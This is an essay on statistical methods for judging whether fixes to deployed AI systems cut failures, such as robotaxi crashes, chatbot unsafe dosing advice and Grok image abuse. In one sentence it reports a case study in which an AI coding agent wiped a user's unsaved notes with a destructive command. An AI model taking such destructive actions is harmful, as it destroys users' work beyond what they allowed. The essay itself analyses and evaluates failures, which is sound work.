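A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, so they concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a stricter target, a death rate half the human one, and estimates that demonstrating it would take about 844 million failure-free miles. The rule of three gives about 422 million miles for that target, which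 the paper doubles as a safety margin.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is well past RAND's figures for injuries and crashes and almost at its minimum for deaths, but that minimum applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately. At 4 million miles a week, a pace Waymo says it has exceeded, driving the 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

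A large difference can be detected much sooner than the 20% difference that RAND assumed. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

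None of this shows whether a particular software update worked, because Waymo pools all its releases. Waymo correctly explains that dividing the miles would reduce statistical power. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, detecting a 25% reduction would take about 330 million miles before the update and as many after it. Even at 4 million miles a week, each period would last more than a year and a half, and Waymo would replace the software many times during that time. An evaluator will do better by counting how often a specific failure occurs per opportunity, such as failures to stop per encounter with a stopped school bus, or by tracking a much more common warning sign, such as hard braking.

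### Bad spells that end on their own

Developers usually fix things after an unusually bad period, when failures tend to fall even without a fix. Suppose a chatbot averages 10 failures a quarter and its underlying failure rate never changes. The worst of 12 quarters will typically have 15 or 16 failures. If the developer responds to that quarter with a useless fix, the next quarter will probably have about 10, and the fix will seem to have cut failures by a third or more.

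Road engineers often rebuild the junctions that had the most crashes last year, and crashes there would usually have fallen even without the work. Engineers call this *regression to the mean*. In a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, researchers ranked the resulting bias among the most serious problems in accident analysis and traced it to sites not being chosen at random.

Their remedy is the *empirical Bayes* method, which blends a site's own record with the record of similar sites. Here is how it would work for a robotaxi company that operates in many cities with about the same number of school bus encounters in each:

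1. Similar cities had 10 violations each on average over the same period, so the expected number is 10.
2. The city where the company installed the fix had 20.
3. The weight on the expected number is E / (E + V), where E is the expected number and V is the variance in the true, long-run numbers between similar cities. If V is also 10, the two numbers get equal weight.
4. The corrected baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.
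5. After the fix the city had 12 violations. The fall is from 15 to 12, or 20%, whereas the raw counts suggest 40%.

The corrected ratio of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 1.56, so even the 20% reduction is uncertain. Without the correction, the ratio is 0.6 and its interval is slightly wider in relative terms. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues stress in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method* that, besides correcting the bias, the method gives a more precise estimate than two or three years of a site's own accidents could.

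Similar cities rarely get exactly half the weight. *Data-Driven Safety Training*, from Missouri's transport department (MoDOT), estimates crashes on a 2.18-mile stretch of highway. National data predicted 9.83 crashes in three years, which the department scaled down to 7.27 to match Missouri's roads. Combining that prediction with the actual count of 9 gave an estimate of 7.81, so the prediction got about 69% of the weight.

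The hard part for AI is finding similar systems. A company with one chatbot has no reference group, though it may be able to use the chatbot's own failure rate over a longer period. A simpler option is to take the baseline from the weeks between deciding on the fix and installing it. Nobody chose those weeks for their high failure rate, so they are a fairer sample of how the old system behaved.

Empirical Bayes can also overcorrect. If the city had 20 violations because a faulty software release had doubled the true rate, the right baseline is 20 and the fix did cut violations by 40%. Waymo attributed its school bus problem to a faulty release. The evaluator therefore has to check the version history before assuming a high count was due to chance.

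Tests can have the same bias. OpenAI built its mental health tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 borderline questions, each of which its old model randomly gets wrong half the time, and keeps the 500 or so it got wrong. If the developer retests the same unchanged model on those questions, it will fail only about 250, which looks like a 50% improvement. The developer should rerun the old model on the finished test and compare the new model's score with that second score.

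### Other changes in the same weeks

A comparison group accounts for changes that affect everyone. Suppose the pharmacy chain installs the fixed chatbot in half its regions and keeps the old version in the others for another three months, and every region has the same number of conversations about doses throughout.

| | Failures before | Failures after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with the fix | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
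| Regions on the old version | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |

Failures fell by 60% in the regions with the fix and by 17% in the regions without it, perhaps because customers had read about a poisoning. Adjusting for the fall in the regions without the fix gives a ratio of 0.40 / 0.83 = 0.48, so the fix cut failures by an estimated 52%. The interval for this ratio is wide, from 0.16 to 1.40, because it depends on four small counts. If the chain had chosen the regions at random, the evaluator could have compared just the two counts after the fix, 8 and 15, which give a ratio of 0.53 and an interval from 0.23 to 1.26.

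Drawing lots also matters because if the chain installs the fix first in the regions with the most failures, those regions will improve more than the others even if the fix is useless.

The held-back customers keep getting unsafe doses during the comparison. A *staggered rollout* reduces this problem, because every region gets the fix and only the order is random. If failures drop in each region when it gets the fix, another event could explain the drops only if it followed the same random schedule. Software companies often release updates in stages, so the comparison may require little more than randomising the order and keeping the logs. Where the harm is severe and the fix is almost certain to work, the developer should install it everywhere at once and accept weaker evidence.

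Withholding a fix from some users can also reveal that it does harm before everyone gets it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) tested an AI tool that writes code changes in response to reviewers' comments, using a control group that got no AI changes. In the first trial, the group with the tool did worse than the control group on the measures being watched. The engineers stopped the trial, redesigned how the tool presented its suggestions, and ran a second trial, which showed no such harm.

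If staff can switch a system on and off, its results can also be compared between days with it and days without it. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes a hospital that used AI support for reading children's X-rays on alternating days. Doctors had to revise the diagnosis the next day in 35 of 405 examinations without the AI and 15 of 262 with it. The ratio of the two revision rates is 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.19. As with the robotaxis, the reduction looks worthwhile but is not yet shown, because the interval includes 1. Some examinations went without AI because of technical faults, and the comparison would be biased if those faults tended to happen on busy days.

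When no group was left without the fix, the evaluator can sometimes rebuild the comparison afterwards. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, a 2026 case study of AI coding agents, does this for five past failures, including one in which an agent wiped unsaved notes with a destructive command. For each failure, the study sets up one copy of the project as it was just before the fix and another with only the fix added, then gives agents the task that caused the failure. This isolates the effect of the fix from other changes but doesn't show how often the dangerous task comes up in real work, so the evaluator still needs the usage log to estimate how many failures the fix prevented.

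Evaluators who rely on tests should run the old and new versions in the same week. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of ChatGPT, found completely different results when it repeated tests on the same model two months apart. An evaluator who tested the old version in March and the new one in May might have credited the fix with a change that also happened in the unfixed model.

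### Trends that were already under way

If failures were already becoming rarer, comparing averages before and after a fix counts that decline as part of the fix's effect. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's unsafe replies per 100,000 conversations about doses fall steadily from 20 to 15 over the six months before the fix, and from 10 to 5 over the six months after it. The average drops from 17.5 to 7.5, or 57%. But if the old trend had continued, the rate would have fallen from 14 to 9, averaging 11.5. Compared with that, the fix cut the rate by 35%.

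An *interrupted time series* makes this comparison formally. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method for health policy, and it needs only one series of regular measurements and a clear start date. In the notation of their 2020 correction, the model is:

Y = β0 + β1·T + β2·X + β3·(T − T0)·X

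Y is the failure rate in month T. X is 0 before the fix and 1 after it, and T0 is the month the fix starts. β1 is the trend before the fix, β2 is the jump at the fix, and β3 is the change in the trend afterwards. For the pharmacy chatbot, T0 is 7, β0 is 21, β1 is −1, β2 is −4 and β3 is 0.

Before the correction, the equation's last term counted time from the start of the study, so β2 did not measure the immediate change at the fix. If the fix had lowered the rate by 4 at once and also steepened the decline by 0.5 a month, the original equation would have given β2 as −0.5. An analyst who read that as the immediate effect would have reported an eighth of the true one.

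Lopez Bernal and colleagues also want the analyst to decide before looking at the data whether to expect a jump, a change of slope or both, because otherwise the analyst can try several shapes and report the one that makes the fix look best. They complain that people often skip this step. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, which makes the interval too narrow unless the analyst allows for it. Modelling the logarithm of the rate works better for rare failures, because a falling straight line eventually predicts fewer than zero failures.

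*Large Language Lovers* (2026) applies the method to a model update. It treats the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the interruption and follows daily sentiment and topics in a Reddit community for people with AI companions. The method works well for an AI update that everyone gets on the same day. If the developer rolls an update out over several weeks, the evaluator should leave those weeks out of both the before and after periods.

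Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call the interrupted time series arguably the "next best" approach when randomisation is impossible. This method compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. It has two serious limits for AI fixes. It cannot separate the fix's effect from that of anything else that happened on the same date, and a chatbot with two or three failures a month will not have a measurable trend. Comparing the results with a group that kept the old version helps with both problems.

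### Published comparisons of deployed fixes

Few developers publish before-and-after comparisons with real counts. One of the clearer examples comes from medicine, where heart monitors implanted under the skin send doctors many false alarms. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* compared the alerts for the same 445 patients before and after several centres switched on an AI filter meant to remove false alarms. The alerts staff had to review fell 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. The average fall was 3.94 alerts per patient (95% interval 0.4 to 7.5), and it differed between centres.

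The filter probably caused less than the full 41% fall in alerts. It suppressed 1,007 alerts after the centres switched it on, so without it staff would have seen 3,516. That is already 745 fewer than before, which accounts for more than 40% of the fall. Measured against the 3,516, the filter cut alerts by 28.6%. This is the better estimate of its effect because the software recorded what it removed, so nobody had to guess how many alerts there would have been without it. To call the fix a success, doctors would also need to know how many of the 1,007 suppressed alerts were real.

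OpenAI's October 2025 study of ChatGPT is much larger but harder to interpret. It estimates that the updated model gives 65% fewer bad replies about mental health than the GPT-5 version of 15 August. Its clinicians instead compared the update with the older GPT-4o, and found 39% fewer undesired replies about mental health (677 reviewed), 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm (630) and 42% fewer about emotional reliance (507). Because the baselines differ, neither set of percentages confirms the other. OpenAI also warns that later measurements may not be comparable with these, because it keeps revising its definitions. As with NHTSA's changed crash rule, applying one definition to both periods would solve this.

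### Failures that move or get worse

A fix can lower the failure rate where the evaluator measures it while the same harm continues elsewhere. In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, compares images Grok posted on X before and after X restricted the feature. About half of the 20,000 images sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

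That is a rate ratio below 0.2, which is a large effect by any standard. However, three things complicate it:

- On 9 January X had limited image generation to paying subscribers, who had made only 22% of the images before. The fall combines a change in the users with any change in the safeguards.
- X announced its technical measures on 14 January, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026), so at least part of the fall came before the announcement.
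- The share says nothing about volume. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before a burst of publicity on 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. If the share of undressed people had stayed the same, 14 times as many images would have shown them.

Users could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app, which X's restrictions did not cover. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The problem therefore continued outside X in a worse form, but this doesn't show that the restrictions pushed people there, because journalists had already reported the explicit images on Grok's site on 7 January, before X restricted anything. To find out, researchers would need counts of these images on the website from before and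 after the restrictions.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tries to measure such movement. In spring 2025 a large deepfake site closed, and the US House of Representatives passed a bill against sexual images made or shared without consent. The study compares a 4chan forum where people request such images with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other forums that had followed a similar trend until then. The forum received on average about 3,294 more posts than its control, an increase the study attributes to the two events. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the p-value is 0.1 and 4chan had been offline for 11 days just before the vote.

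A fix can also change the kind of failures that remain. *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System* compares two versions of software that marks possible aneurysms, using the same 404 brain scans. The update cut false marks by 24%, from 1.16 to 0.879 per scan, and found almost the same share of real aneurysms (93.9%, compared with 94.3% before). But the remaining false marks appeared in different places and patterns, so a radiologist who had learned where to distrust the old version would have had to relearn this for the new one.

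The share of each kind of failure is a poor guide to whether that kind has become more or less common. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out, when one kind of crash falls by more than the total, its share shrinks and the combined share of the other kinds grows. Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers, even though Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile. An evaluator should compare rates for each kind separately.

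Severe failures also need a separate count. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's unsafe replies fall from 40 to 20 over the same amount of use, but those that recommend more than twice the maximum dose rise from 4 to 8. The overall ratio is 0.5, while the ratio for the most dangerous replies is 2, with an interval from about 0.6 to 6.6. These counts are too small to show that the fix made severe failures more common, but they are reason enough to read all eight conversations.

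Sometimes a fix makes failures less harmful without making them rarer. *FIRE* (2026) evaluates guardrails for software experiments that run in contact with live systems. Of these experiments, 46% ran before the guardrails and 46% ran after all of them were active. Faults still occurred afterwards, but none placed any recorded burden on resources. The paper presents this as successful containment and explicitly not as a lower fault rate. A regulator would have had to count both faults and damage to see the improvement and know that faults were still occurring.

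| What may happen after a fix | What to count as well |
|---|---|
| The harm continues on another product or website | The same failure, under the same rule, wherever the developer offers the system |
| Mild failures disappear and severe ones remain | A separate rate for each level of severity |
| The system refuses or avoids the task | Refusals, and how often customers ask or cars meet a school bus |
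| A new kind of failure replaces the old one | Rates for related failures, such as cars hit from behind while waiting for a bus |
| Failures continue but do less harm | Failures and the resulting harm, separately |

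## Estimating the effect from partial records

An evaluator who has only some of the records can still estimate a fix's effect by making an assumption about the missing ones and showing how the estimate changes if that assumption is wrong. Public lists of AI incidents rarely allow even this kind of estimate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of published failures of AI agents, warns against using its counts to judge whether a safeguard works.

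Developers' records can have four kinds of gap:

- Some failures never reached the log.
- The developer has some cases but withholds them.
- An automatic detector counted the failures and made mistakes.
- Nobody outside the company knows the exposure.

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's log contains 80 unsafe replies in 400,000 conversations about doses before the fix, and 40 in another 400,000 after it. The observed rate ratio is 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.73. Most of the examples below start from these counts.

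### Failures that never reached the log

A change in detection distorts the rate ratio by a predictable factor:

observed ratio = true ratio × (detection probability after / detection probability before)

Suppose the evaluator plants failures in both periods and finds that detection fell from 80% to 50%. The 80 failures logged before the fix then represent 100 real ones, and the 40 logged after it represent 80. The fix therefore cut failures by 20%, although logged failures fell by 50%.

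The correction also widens the interval. If the two detection probabilities were known exactly, the interval would run from 0.55 to 1.17. If each were estimated from 50 planted failures, it would run from 0.49 to 1.31. Either way, the evaluator can no longer rule out that the fix did nothing.

Detection can also improve. If it rose from 50% to 80% of failures, a fix that halved the true failure rate would give an observed ratio of 0.8.

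A fix can change the detection probability even if the detector stays the same. Suppose the chatbot gave 50 blatant unsafe replies, of which the detector caught 90%, and 50 that spread the dose over several messages, of which it caught 20%. The log showed 55 failures. The fix removes all the blatant replies and none of the others, so the log now shows 10. The observed ratio of failures after the fix to failures before it is 0.18, but the true ratio is 0.5. To avoid this error, the evaluator has to measure detection separately for each kind of failure.

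Often nobody has measured detection at all. The evaluator can then calculate the *tipping point*, which is how far detection would have to fall to explain the whole improvement. It equals the observed ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, the fix had no effect if detection halved, whether from 80% to 40% or from 60% to 30%. A similar calculation for the top of the interval, 0.73, shows when the improvement stops being statistically clear. A good report would give both:

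Logged unsafe replies per conversation fell by 50% (95% interval: 27% to 66%). The fix's effect is not statistically clear if the share of unsafe replies detected fell below 73% of its earlier level. If that share halved, the estimated effect is zero.

The report should then discuss whether such a fall is likely. It probably isn't if the same detector ran with the same settings and the same staff reviewed its flags, unless the fix changed the kind of failure that remains. If somebody raised the detector's threshold in the same week, a halving is quite possible.

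Large changes in detection are common in counts based on news stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what listed companies disclose to investors, notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A company that becomes famous between two periods may seem to get worse. Abraham and colleagues use Google Trends data to separate changes in public attention from changes in risk, but journalists can lose interest in a kind of failure that people still search for.

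*Where ADS Crashes Differ* applies a tipping-point analysis to robotaxis. The share of robotaxi crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is only 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes. A language model sorted the robotaxi crashes by type, using descriptions written by the robotaxi companies. To explain away the difference, the model would have to have missed more than half of the crashes of this type. An error that large is possible, because the same model recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the robotaxi was the striking vehicle. The study attributes this to the companies' descriptions. A tipping point is reassuring only if there is evidence that the actual error is well below it.

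### Two lists that overlap

If outsiders keep their own list of failures, the evaluator can estimate how many failures are missing from both that list and the company's log. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. Suppose the company's log lists 40 unsafe replies, and pharmacists and poison control centres list 30, 20 of which are also in the company's log.

1. The company logged 20 of the outsiders' 30 failures, or two thirds.
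2. If it also logged two thirds of all failures, its 40 are two thirds of 60.
3. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different failures.
4. About 10 failures are therefore in neither list.

Chance alone makes the total uncertain, from about 50 to 70.

The calculation assumes that being in one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be in the other. This is usually false for AI failures, because people tend to notice the same conspicuous cases. Suppose there were 100 failures, 40 of them conspicuous and 60 quiet. The company logs 30 of the conspicuous ones and 10 of the quiet ones, while outsiders list 26 and 4. About 20 of the conspicuous failures will be in both lists, and at most one or two of the quiet ones. The evaluator sees the same numbers as before, 40 in the company's list, 30 in the outsiders' list and about 20 in both, and estimates 60 failures when there were 100.

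News reports are especially prone to this problem. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from them over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. If a company searches its logs after reading about a case in the news, the lists overlap even more, and the estimate is best read as a minimum.

Estimating conspicuous and quiet failures separately reduces the error, but the lists may share almost no quiet failures on which to base an estimate. A third list also helps, because the evaluator can use it to check how strongly the other two depend on each other. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) presents intervals for lists that are not independent.

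Two other errors push the estimate up. The lists overlap too little if customers who complain to the company don't tell a pharmacist. The evaluator may also fail to match records of the same case. If redaction hides the dates of 5 of the 20 shared cases, the evaluator finds 15 matches and estimates 80 failures instead of 60.

To judge a fix, the evaluator estimates the total number of failures before and after it. Suppose that after the fix the company logs 20 failures, outsiders list 18, and 6 are in both. The company's count has fallen from 40 to 20, but the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 6 = 60, the same as before. The company now seems to log a third of all failures instead of two thirds. But with only 6 shared cases, the total could be anywhere from about 30 to 80, so the result justifies investigating the log but doesn't prove that the fix failed.

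Correcting for missed cases can change a comparison between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) covers cases of the nerve disease ALS among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rates were 0.57 per 100,000 people a year for those deployed to the war and 0.38 for the others, a ratio of 1.5. The corrected rates were 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of 1.7, because the records had missed a larger share of the deployed cases.

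If the lists depend on each other in the same way in both periods, much of the resulting error cancels out of the rate ratio. Such stable dependence is more plausible when the sources stay the same. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), which estimates deaths at sea that no reporting system recorded, could treat its sources as constant because all of them operated throughout the study. Evaluators of AI failures often can't make this assumption because new reporting laws and databases keep appearing.

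### Cases the developer withholds

When a developer withholds records, the evaluator at least knows how many are missing. Suppose the evaluator draws 1,000 sessions at random after the fix. The developer hands over 800, which contain 8 failures, and withholds 200, citing lawsuits and customer contracts.

If none of the 200 withheld sessions contains a failure, the failure rate is 8 / 1,000, or 0.8%. If all of them do, it is 208 / 1,000, or 20.8%. The rate in the sample must lie between these figures, whatever the reason for the withholding. Ignoring the 200 gives a rate of 1%, but this assumes that they fail at the same rate as the others. A conversation that led to a lawsuit is more likely than most to contain a failure, and also more likely to be withheld.

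Bounds this wide can't show whether a fix worked. If the failure rate before the fix was 2%, with no sessions withheld, the rate after it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 10.4 times as high. The tipping point is more informative. Twelve failures among the withheld sessions would bring the rate back to 2%, so the fix had no effect if those sessions failed six times as often as the others.

The evaluator can narrow the bounds by learning more about the 200 sessions:

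| What the evaluator learns or assumes | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.8% |
| 150 of the 200 never mention a medicine, so they can't contain an unsafe dose | 5.8% |
| The withheld sessions fail at most three times as often as the others | 1.4% |
| A random 50 of the 200, read in a secure room, contain no failures | 1.8%, with 95% confidence |

The random sample is the best of these options because it replaces an assumption with evidence. It is also a small burden, since the evaluator reads only 50 sessions and takes none away. If a developer refuses even this, the regulator has a reason to take the upper bound seriously. The weakest option is to assume that the withheld sessions fail at most three times as often, since the developer's lawyers chose which sessions to withhold. In every case the evaluator still has to allow for chance, because the 1,000 sessions are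 only a sample of the chatbot's use.

Bounds can also be wide enough to reverse a published finding. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds that one vehicle turned across another's path in a smaller share of robotaxis' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The robotaxis' share is still only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human one if every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn counts as this type. But for some crashes, the field for the vehicles' movements contains only "other", "unknown" or "see narrative". If all of those count as well, the robotaxis' share is higher than the human one in nine of ten versions of the comparison. The finding therefore depends on most of the unclear crashes being of other types, which is likely but not certain.

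Missing details in a record can matter as much as missing records. The same study used a language model to judge from each written description whether a human driver would have reported the crash to the police. The model judged that drivers would not have reported 17.9% of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed, because the companies' descriptions never mentioned the airbag, although another field in the same reports did.

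### Detectors that make mistakes

Developers often use another AI model to find failures in their chatbots' conversations. The detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual correction, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

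failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top of the fraction removes the false alarms, and the bottom scales the rest up to include the failures that the detector missed.

Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, and the share of conversations it flags falls from 0.3% to 0.2% after the fix. The failure rate was (0.003 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.25%, before the fix and about 0.125% afterwards. The failure rate halved even though flags fell by only a third, because about 0.1% of conversations trigger a false alarm in both periods.

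The result depends very little on sensitivity. A detector that caught only 60% of failures in both periods would also show a halving. Tiny errors in specificity, however, change the answer completely:

| Specificity before and after | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% and 99.95% | 0.31% | 0.19% | 0.60 |
| 99.9% and 99.9% | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.50 |
| 99.85% and 99.85% | 0.19% | 0.06% | 0.33 |
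| 99.8% and 99.8% | 0.125% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% and 100% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1 |

In the last row, the developer removed the detector's false alarms in the same update as the fix. Flags fell from 0.3% to 0.2% as before, but the fix had no effect. The whole fall came from a 0.1-percentage-point increase in specificity.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rule-breaking posts online, where false positives are the main source of error when violations are rare. Its correction is exact only if the detector's error rates are known, and it fails if the detector does worse on the riskiest content than on the content used to measure those rates.

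Measuring specificity precisely enough for this correction takes a very large number of conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 negative examples to estimate a specificity of 96.8% for a model that compared reviewers' comments. With that specificity, the correction works only if the model flags more than 3.2% of cases. That limit was acceptable for the study, but if a chatbot detector made no mistakes on 94 harmless conversations, the evaluator would know only that its specificity was above about 97%. To measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to read about 96,000 harmless conversations.

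Reading only the flagged conversations takes far less work. In the example, clinicians who read 200 random flags from each period would find about 133 real failures before the fix and 100 after it. The share of conversations with a confirmed failure therefore fell from 0.3% × 133/200 = 0.2% to 0.2% × 100/200 = 0.1%. The ratio is 0.5, and calculating it does not require the specificity. The evaluator must still check that sensitivity did not change, for example with planted failures.

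The detector's sensitivity can change even if the detector doesn't, because a fix changes how the chatbot writes. For example, if the new version adds "ask your pharmacist" to every reply, the detector may start to treat unsafe doses as safe. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of measured error rates for several models assumes that the detector makes the same errors on all of them. The evaluator should therefore measure the error rates on replies from both versions.

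When a weak detector flags nothing, that is not evidence of safety. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that judged the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. When such a judge reports no failures, the formula has nothing to scale up, and only an independent human check can put an upper bound on the true failure rate.

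The formula can also give a negative failure rate, which analysts usually replace with zero. In the antibody-test simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), this made the average estimate too high when fewer than about 5% of people had antibodies and specificity was 95% or less. Doing the same after a successful fix would make the estimate of the remaining failure rate too high on average.

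### When nobody outside knows the exposure

If the developer publishes the number of failures but not the amount of use, the evaluator can replace exposure with a *proxy*, a figure that should rise and fall with it, such as app users, web traffic or fleet size. Suppose the pharmacy's app had 1 million users before the fix and 1.25 million after, while unsafe replies fell from 80 to 40. Failures per user fell by 60%, an after-to-before ratio of 0.4.

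This estimate assumes that the average user asks about doses as often as before. That would be wrong if the fix makes the chatbot refer most such questions to a pharmacist and users stop asking. If each user asks half as many of these questions, exposure actually fell by 37.5%, and the ratio is 0.8.

A regulator can also use a tipping point here, which is the drop in exposure that would mean the fix had no effect. If failures halved, the failure rate stayed the same only if exposure also halved. Even without exact usage figures, a regulator that knows use did not fall can say that the failure rate fell by at least half, apart from chance and provided detection stayed the same. The claim that use did not fall is often the easiest to establish, because companies like to announce growth.

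An alternative is to compare the failure with one that the fix should not affect. Suppose the chatbot's wrong answers about opening hours rose from 200 to 240 over the same period because more people were using it. Unsafe doses fell to 0.5 times their old number, while wrong opening hours rose to 1.2 times theirs. The ratio is 0.5/1.2 = 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.64. This comparison also corrects for any change in detection that affects both kinds of failure equally, such as a shortage of reviewers.

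This method fails if the fix or another change in the same update affects the comparison failure. If a new model gave wrong opening hours a quarter less often, use must have grown by 60%, and the true ratio is 0.31. If use stayed the same and the new model gave wrong opening hours twice as often, the ratio would appear to be 0.25 when it was 0.5. The evaluator should choose the comparison failure before seeing the counts.

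Robotaxi researchers need methods that work without mileage data because Waymo publishes its mileage but most of its rivals don't, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses *quasi-induced exposure*, which estimates how much a car drives from how often it is hit from behind. Human drivers as a group hit another car from behind as often as they are hit. Robotaxis hit another car from behind only 0.12 times as often as they were hit, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23.

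The method assumes that careful and careless drivers are equally likely to be hit from behind. If robotaxis brake abruptly and get hit more often, they seem to drive more than they do, which makes their rate of hitting other cars look too low. The method can be checked against an independent study that used mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared Waymo with human drivers in four cities. It found that Waymo's cars hit another car from behind 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and that others hit them from behind 40% less often. From these figures, the method would put Waymo's rate of hitting cars from behind at about 0.15 times the human rate, compared with 0.09 times when mileage is used. The method would therefore understate Waymo's advantage slightly, but would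 still correctly show that its cars hit others from behind less often than human drivers do.

### Human crashes that nobody reported

Published comparisons of robotaxis and human drivers have to account for the many human crashes that go unrecorded. Robotaxi companies must report even small crashes to NHTSA, but many human drivers don't call the police after a crash, so comparing the two sets of records directly makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

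The usual remedy is to scale up the human crashes, with factors from a 2023 NHTSA report by Blincoe, Wang and colleagues. Waymo uses it as follows:

| Kind of crash | Human crashes assumed missing from police records | Police count multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 32% | 1.47 |
| Airbag deployed | None | 1 |
| Serious injury or death | None | 1 |
| Property damage only (not in the main results) | 60% in one place on Waymo's site, 69.7% in another | 2.5 or 3.3 |

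The adjustment makes a fairly small difference for injuries. In Waymo's data up to March 2026, Waymo's rate of injury crashes per mile is 73% lower than that of human drivers before the adjustment and 82% lower after it. The unadjusted rates would be equal only if Waymo had reported about a quarter of its own injury crashes.

The factor matters much more for minor crashes, where the two figures on Waymo's own site would produce human crash rates that differ by a third. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) stopped showing comparisons with all police-reported crashes on its main page, explaining that California's police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. It kept the results available for download.

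Waymo concedes that it can't easily calculate a margin of error for the injury factor, which combines police and insurance data with a telephone survey, and that one national figure may not fit every city. That mismatch could be large, judging by the studies that *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites. About two thirds of road injuries in Queensland had no matching police record, and in France the police recorded only 37.7% of casualties in one linked dataset. Even among vehicle occupants in New Zealand who went to hospital, the police recorded fewer than two thirds. If American police also miss serious injuries, Waymo's decision not to adjust for them works against Waymo.

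Teoh and colleagues raise a different objection, that the method assumes the crashes people don't report to the police resemble the minor crashes robotaxi companies have to report. A robotaxi company may report a touch that a human driver would not call a crash. They removed robotaxi crashes instead of adding human crashes. They read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. They kept 22% of the robotaxi crashes, including those marked "maybe".

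By this method, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40. This result depends on the filter. Without it, Waymo's count for the same period would be 372 crashes, and its crash rate would be 1.8 times the human one.

Waymo would match human drivers if it had about 203 reportable crashes. To reach that number, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, or 45%. Across all robotaxi companies, the police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the comparison, the ratio would rise to about 0.56, which is still a clear advantage for Waymo, though much smaller than 68%. The researchers think their method instead counts too many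 crashes as reportable, because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes that they judged clearly reportable.

Other researchers compare robotaxis with a different group of human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early robotaxis in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services, and found that robotaxis with a human safety driver crashed about as often as the humans did. Professional drivers in the same city are arguably a fairer comparison than the general public. But the study had only about a million miles of data from Waymo's driverless pilot, so it is of little use for judging Waymo today.

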